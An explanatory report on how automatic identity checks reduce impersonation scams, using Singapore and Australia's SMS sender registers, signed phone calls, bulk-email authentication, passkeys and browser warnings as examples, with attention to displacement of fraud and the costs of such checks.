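AI labels depend on honest tools and honest users, so they work better for content from hobbyists and advertisers than from impostors. An impostor won't tick a box that declares the use of AI, and can remove a file's metadata by taking a screenshot. Dana also needs to know whether a post comes from Northfield Bank, but an AI label only indicates how someone made the picture in it.

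Most of what deceived Dana, such as the copied logo, involved no AI, so an AI label would not have applied. Even if AI had written the message, social media platforms' labels would not have covered it, because it reached her by text and web page.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 impostor posts on a social media platform use a bank's name and 30 of them include an AI-made picture. If the platform labels a third of AI-made pictures, as in the audit of deepfakes, 10 of the posts will carry a label and 90 won't. Even if it labelled every AI-made picture, 70 posts would have no label.

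A platform can correctly label a genuine post as AI-made and leave an impostor's post unlabelled. Suppose Northfield advertises a savings account with an AI-made picture of a beach, and the platform labels it. An impostor copies a real photograph of a Northfield branch from the bank's website and posts it with a link to a fake login page. The impostor's post gets no label, so a customer who treats AI labels as warnings will be warier of the bank's advertisement than of the fake post.

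## What happens when software checks identity and blocks what fails?

Padlocks, badges, credentials and AI labels work only if a person notices the mark and knows what it means. Phone networks, mail services, login systems and browsers can instead check identity automatically and block or relabel whatever fails. These checks can nearly eliminate the particular forgery they look for. It is harder to show that fewer people lose money as a result, because governments usually introduce several measures at once and impostors change their methods.

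### Registers of sender names for text messages

A register of approved sender names stops impostors from putting any name they like above a bulk text:

1. Northfield Bank applies to register its name, and its phone company checks that the bank has a right to it, for example because it matches a trademark.
2. The register's operator shares the approved names with the companies that carry bulk texts.
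3. When a text arrives under a name, the carrier checks whether the name is registered and whether the sender may use it.
4. If the check fails, the carrier blocks the text or replaces the name with a warning.

With a register, the fake text Dana received would not have shown the bank's name or appeared in the thread of real messages. A register is also stricter than email authentication. Lookalike domains pass email authentication, but an invented sender name such as "Northfield-Alerts" gets the warning unless somebody approves it.

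Singapore opened a voluntary register of SMS sender names in March 2022 and made registration compulsory on 31 January 2023. The Ministry of Home Affairs said in its *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Relevance of ScamShield Mobile App* that carriers would block unregistered names after a six-month transition. But Smart Nation's *SMS Sender ID Registry (SSIR)*, a government information page, still describes a softer rule. Under that rule, the network checks the sender but delivers unregistered texts with the label "Likely-SCAM", so recipients still have to heed the warning.

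| Period | Register | Change in scams that began with a text |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 to mid-2022 | Voluntary from March 2022 | −64% |
| Three months from 31 January 2023 | Newly compulsory | −70% |
| 2024 to 2025 | Compulsory throughout | −65% (1,285 cases to 450) |

The first figure makes the register look more effective because it starts from a surge. Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA, also said texts accounted for about 10% of scam reports in 2021 and 8% in the second quarter of 2022. Police counted 23,933 scams in 2021 and 13,576 in the first half of 2022. These figures imply about 600 text scams in an average quarter of 2021 and 540 in the second quarter of 2022, a fall of roughly a tenth.

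The 70% figure is better evidence for compulsory registration. Only 198 organisations had registered by October 2022, so impostors could still use thousands of unprotected names. By December 2023, nearly 4,000 had registered, according to IMDA. But the regulator doesn't give the case numbers behind the percentage, and phone companies had also begun scanning texts for scams in 2022.

The register can't explain much of the third fall, because it had already been compulsory for nearly a year when 2024 began. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), attributes the fall to newer measures and stronger enforcement. Police cut off more than 105,000 scam-related phone lines in 2025, and phone companies blocked around 40 million suspect texts.

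Government agencies in Singapore now send nearly all their texts under a single name, "gov.sg". By August 2026 they had sent 360 million, and the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that no scam text had ever come from that name. This is strong evidence that the name is hard to forge by text, but it doesn't show how many people fell for government impostors who used another name or channel.

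Australia's register of SMS sender names took effect on 1 July 2026. Carriers replace unregistered names with "Unverified" and group those texts in one thread, whether they come from Australia or overseas. The regulator, ACMA, says in *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026) that it chose labels over blocking to give honest senders time to register. Phone companies face penalties of up to A$250,000 for each breach. ACMA had published no results when the register launched.

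"Likely-SCAM" is an accusation that will sometimes be false, while "Unverified" leaves the reader to decide. No published experiment seems to have compared the two labels.

### Signed phone calls

A caller can also display a false number. In the US, large phone companies have had to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN since June 2021. The caller's phone company attaches a signed statement to the call, and the recipient's company checks the signature. The statement has three levels:

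- **A** means that the company knows the customer and the customer has a right to the number.
- **B** means that the company knows the customer but not whether the number is theirs.
- **C** means only that the company passed the call on, for example from abroad.

A signature shows which company vouched for the call but not whether the caller is honest, so an impostor who rents a number legitimately can get an A rating. Older parts of the phone network also can't carry the signature, so it may be lost before the call arrives.

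The company can also wrongly vouch for a call. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The calls displayed a local political figure's number. Lingo Telecom, the company that put them on the network, had signed them at level A and later paid $1 million to settle the regulator's case.

Singapore uses a simpler rule that needs no signature. Since December 2022, its phone companies have blocked calls that arrive from abroad but display a Singapore fixed-line or mobile number. Overseas calls displaying the country's +65 prefix fell 97%, from about 700 million in the first nine months of 2022 to 18 million in the same period of 2023. The companies assessed 12 million of those 18 million as spoofed and blocked them. India's communications minister has credited government measures with a similar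 drop in spoofed calls there, according to the Deccan Chronicle.

These counts show that one kind of forgery almost stopped. Impostors then turned to genuine local numbers. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* says that criminal groups were increasingly using local SIM cards obtained through other people or dishonest shops. Cases of government impersonation, which mostly begin with a phone call or WhatsApp message, more than doubled from 1,504 in 2024 to 3,363 in 2025. There were 1,363 cases in the first half of 2026, down from 1,772 a year earlier.

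### Did the fraud move elsewhere?

When criminals who lose one method switch to another, which is called displacement, a fall in one kind of fraud overstates the benefit. Singapore's police publish how scammers first contacted their victims, which allows a rough check for displacement. The table draws on the 2024 brief, the 2026 mid-year brief and the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*.

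| First contact | 2024 | 2025 | Change | First half of 2026, against a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | 1,285 | 450 | −65% | not given |
| Phone call | 6,739 | 5,477 | −19% | −49% |
| Messaging apps | 15,145 | 9,355 | −38% | −2% |
| Social media | 14,991 | 10,448 | −30% | −24% |
| Online shopping sites | 5,079 | 3,804 | −25% | +2% |
| All scams | 51,501 | 37,308 | −28% | −14% |

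Between 2021 and 2024, while registration became compulsory, the yearly number of scams more than doubled. Text scams fell from about 2,400 to 1,285 over the same period. If all the missing text scams had moved to other channels, they would explain only about 4% of the overall increase. The true share could be larger, because text scams might have increased without the register.

Fraud fell in every channel in the table in 2025, so there is no sign that it simply moved from one channel to another that year. The police still say that scammers are moving from phone lines to online platforms, noting that they disrupted 19% fewer phone lines but 72% more websites in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Those figures depend partly on where the police looked. The small fall in messaging-app cases, compared with a halving of phone cases, is better evidence of a shift.

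Scammers get around the text message register by using Apple's iMessage, which travels over the internet and so isn't covered. Those posing as courier companies send messages from overseas numbers or from email addresses made of random characters. In November 2025 the authorities ordered Apple and Google to stop people from imitating "gov.sg" and the names of government agencies on their messaging services.

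The clearest candidate for possible displacement is between social networks. In Singapore, Meta began checking the government-issued identification of all Facebook advertisers and of some Facebook pages, chosen by risk. Such a check can work without users noticing anything. Scams that started on Facebook fell by about 38% in July to September 2025 from the same months of 2024. But cases on Telegram fell by 45% over the whole year, so something other than identity checks may explain much of the drop on Facebook.

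Meanwhile, TikTok cases rose by 38%. Based on the published shares, cases fell by about 3,500 on Facebook in 2025 and rose by about 740 on TikTok, so at most about a fifth of Facebook's decline could have moved to TikTok. After TikTok came under the same code of practice in September 2025, its cases fell too.

### Compulsory authentication for bulk email

Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to set up SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC policy. Yahoo introduced similar rules. Google later reported that the number of unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%, with 265 billion fewer in 2024.

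Google's figure measures missing authentication, and much of the fall probably came from honest companies setting it up. The rules also accept a DMARC policy of "none", so a bank can comply without asking receiving mail servers to reject forgeries. Impostors can comply too, for their own lookalike domains.

The indirect benefit may be larger. Suppose that of 100 unauthenticated messages, 95 are honest and five are forged. If 65 of the honest ones become authenticated, 35 unauthenticated messages remain and the forged share rises from 5% to 14%. Mail services, which used to let forgeries through to avoid blocking honest mail, can then block unauthenticated mail with fewer mistakes.

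### Why a passkey fails on a lookalike site

A passkey is a secret key that replaces a password. A security key is a small physical device that holds such a secret. Both depend on the browser checking the domain, so Dana doesn't have to:

1. Dana creates a passkey on `northfield.example`. Her phone makes a pair of keys, sends the public one to the bank and stores the secret one with the bank's domain.
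2. When she logs in, the bank's site sends a random number for her phone to sign.
3. The browser tells the phone which domain is open, and the phone looks for a passkey that belongs to it.
4. Dana unlocks the phone with her fingerprint, and the phone signs the number together with the domain that the browser reported.
5. The bank checks the signature and the domain.

On `northfield-alerts.example`, the phone finds no passkey at step 3. If the fake page requests the passkey for `northfield.example`, the browser refuses because the domains don't match. The impostor can't relay the bank's random number either, because step 5 would reveal the wrong domain. A six-digit code isn't tied to a domain, so the impostor could ask Dana for it and use it on the real site.

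Google has strong evidence that security keys stop phishing. In 2018 it told the news site KrebsOnSecurity that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began to require the keys. In 2019 it published research with two American universities on its users' accounts, which found that codes sent by text stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, while security keys stopped all of both. People who choose security keys are probably more careful than others, but the keys' design gives good reason to expect a result close to 100%.

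Singapore's national login system, Singpass, introduced passkeys on 1 July 2026, first for iPhone users on mobile browsers. It still accepts older methods, including codes sent by text, so that nobody loses access. A fake page can therefore claim that passkeys aren't working and ask for a code instead. Account recovery creates a similar risk if an impostor can persuade a help desk that they are Dana and have lost their phone.

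Passkeys also can't stop someone from willingly paying a criminal. In 80.8% of the scams that Singapore's police recorded in the first half of 2026, victims made the transfer themselves, and in most cases the scammer never controlled their account. Of the S$410.6 million lost, only S$9.6 million was lost to phishing and S$90.8 million to government impersonation, in which a caller typically told the victim to move money to a "safety account". Phishing losses had already fallen by two-thirds, from S$30.0 million a year earlier, before Singpass offered passkeys.

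Approval can fail even without a stolen password. In the courier scams, some victims used their bank's own security app to authorise a payment they thought was a small delivery fee. The app correctly confirmed that the customer was present, but the customer had misunderstood the payment.

Singapore's banks have therefore added checks that don't depend on anyone's identity. They hold or block transfers that would drain large sums from accounts with big balances, and impose a waiting period after a customer raises a transfer limit. In June 2026 they also removed the nickname feature from PayNow, the country's instant payment service, because anyone could invent a nickname and scammers had used the feature to pose as other people or organisations.

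Even a correct warning fails when a scammer is persuasive enough. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of people who still believe a scammer despite police advice. They had done so 18 times by the end of June 2026.

### Full-page browser warnings

Browsers check the pages people open against lists of known phishing and malware sites, and show a full-page warning when they find a match. People can usually continue past the warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often they did, using anonymous records from Firefox and Chrome of more than 25 million warnings during May and June 2013.

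| Warning | Continued in Firefox | Continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back when warned about phishing pages, contrary to the common belief that nobody heeds warnings. A much smaller share heeded certificate warnings. These often appeared on harmless sites with a badly configured certificate, so some people who continued were right to do so. Firefox required three clicks to continue past a certificate warning, while Chrome required one. But Firefox also remembered people's exceptions, which removed some repeat warnings from its count.

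These figures describe browsers from 2013 and don't reliably indicate current rates. Recent field data on the same scale is hard to find, and the later experiment by Petelka and colleagues used a task that made turning back easy.

A warning can appear only after somebody has found the fake page. Singapore's government analyses more than 600,000 websites a day with machine learning and passes the malicious ones to partners such as Google's Safe Browsing, which supplies browsers with their lists of dangerous sites. The government says the system prevents millions of attempted visits a month, though not every attempted visit would have led to someone being defrauded.

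Official counts of blocked sites also need careful reading. The February 2026 police brief reported more than 20,000 a month, while the August brief reported more than 15,000. Each described its figure as almost double the previous rate.

### What automatic checks cost

Small senders bear much of the cost of a register. Singapore originally charged S$1,000 for up to ten names but now charges S$200 for each name. A clinic with one name now pays a fifth as much, while a sender with more than five names pays more. Foreign organisations need a Singapore business number to register, according to Global Compliance News (2022).

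In Australia, one category of phone company can register SMS sender names only for organisations with an Australian business number, according to the regulator's guidance (ACMA, 2025). ACMA's *Small businesses and community groups urged to act before SMS changes* (2026) warns that a sports club that does not act in time will have its training reminders grouped with possible scams.

These errors also weaken the label. If thousands of honest clubs and clinics never register, people will see "Unverified" on many genuine reminders and learn to ignore it, as some participants in the link-warning experiments did after false alarms. Blocking avoids that problem but creates a worse one when it stops a genuine text about a hospital appointment.

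Automatic checks also concentrate power and risk in a few gatekeepers. If a phone company approves the wrong applicant, an impostor gets a verified name that every recipient's phone will treat as genuine. Gatekeepers vary in quality, and a system can depend heavily on the least careful ones. In the first half of 2026, two of Singapore's mobile brands, SIMBA and eight Telecom, accounted for about 22,500 of the more than 47,500 scam-related lines that police disrupted, though their prices or size may partly explain this.

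The last drawback is less privacy. A carrier has to scan the content of texts to filter scams, and Singpass analyses around three million transactions a day for signs of misuse. Singapore has also proposed a law to let police exchange more scam-related information with banks, phone companies and online platforms. Passkeys need much less monitoring, because Dana's phone and browser check the domain and the secret key never leaves her device.
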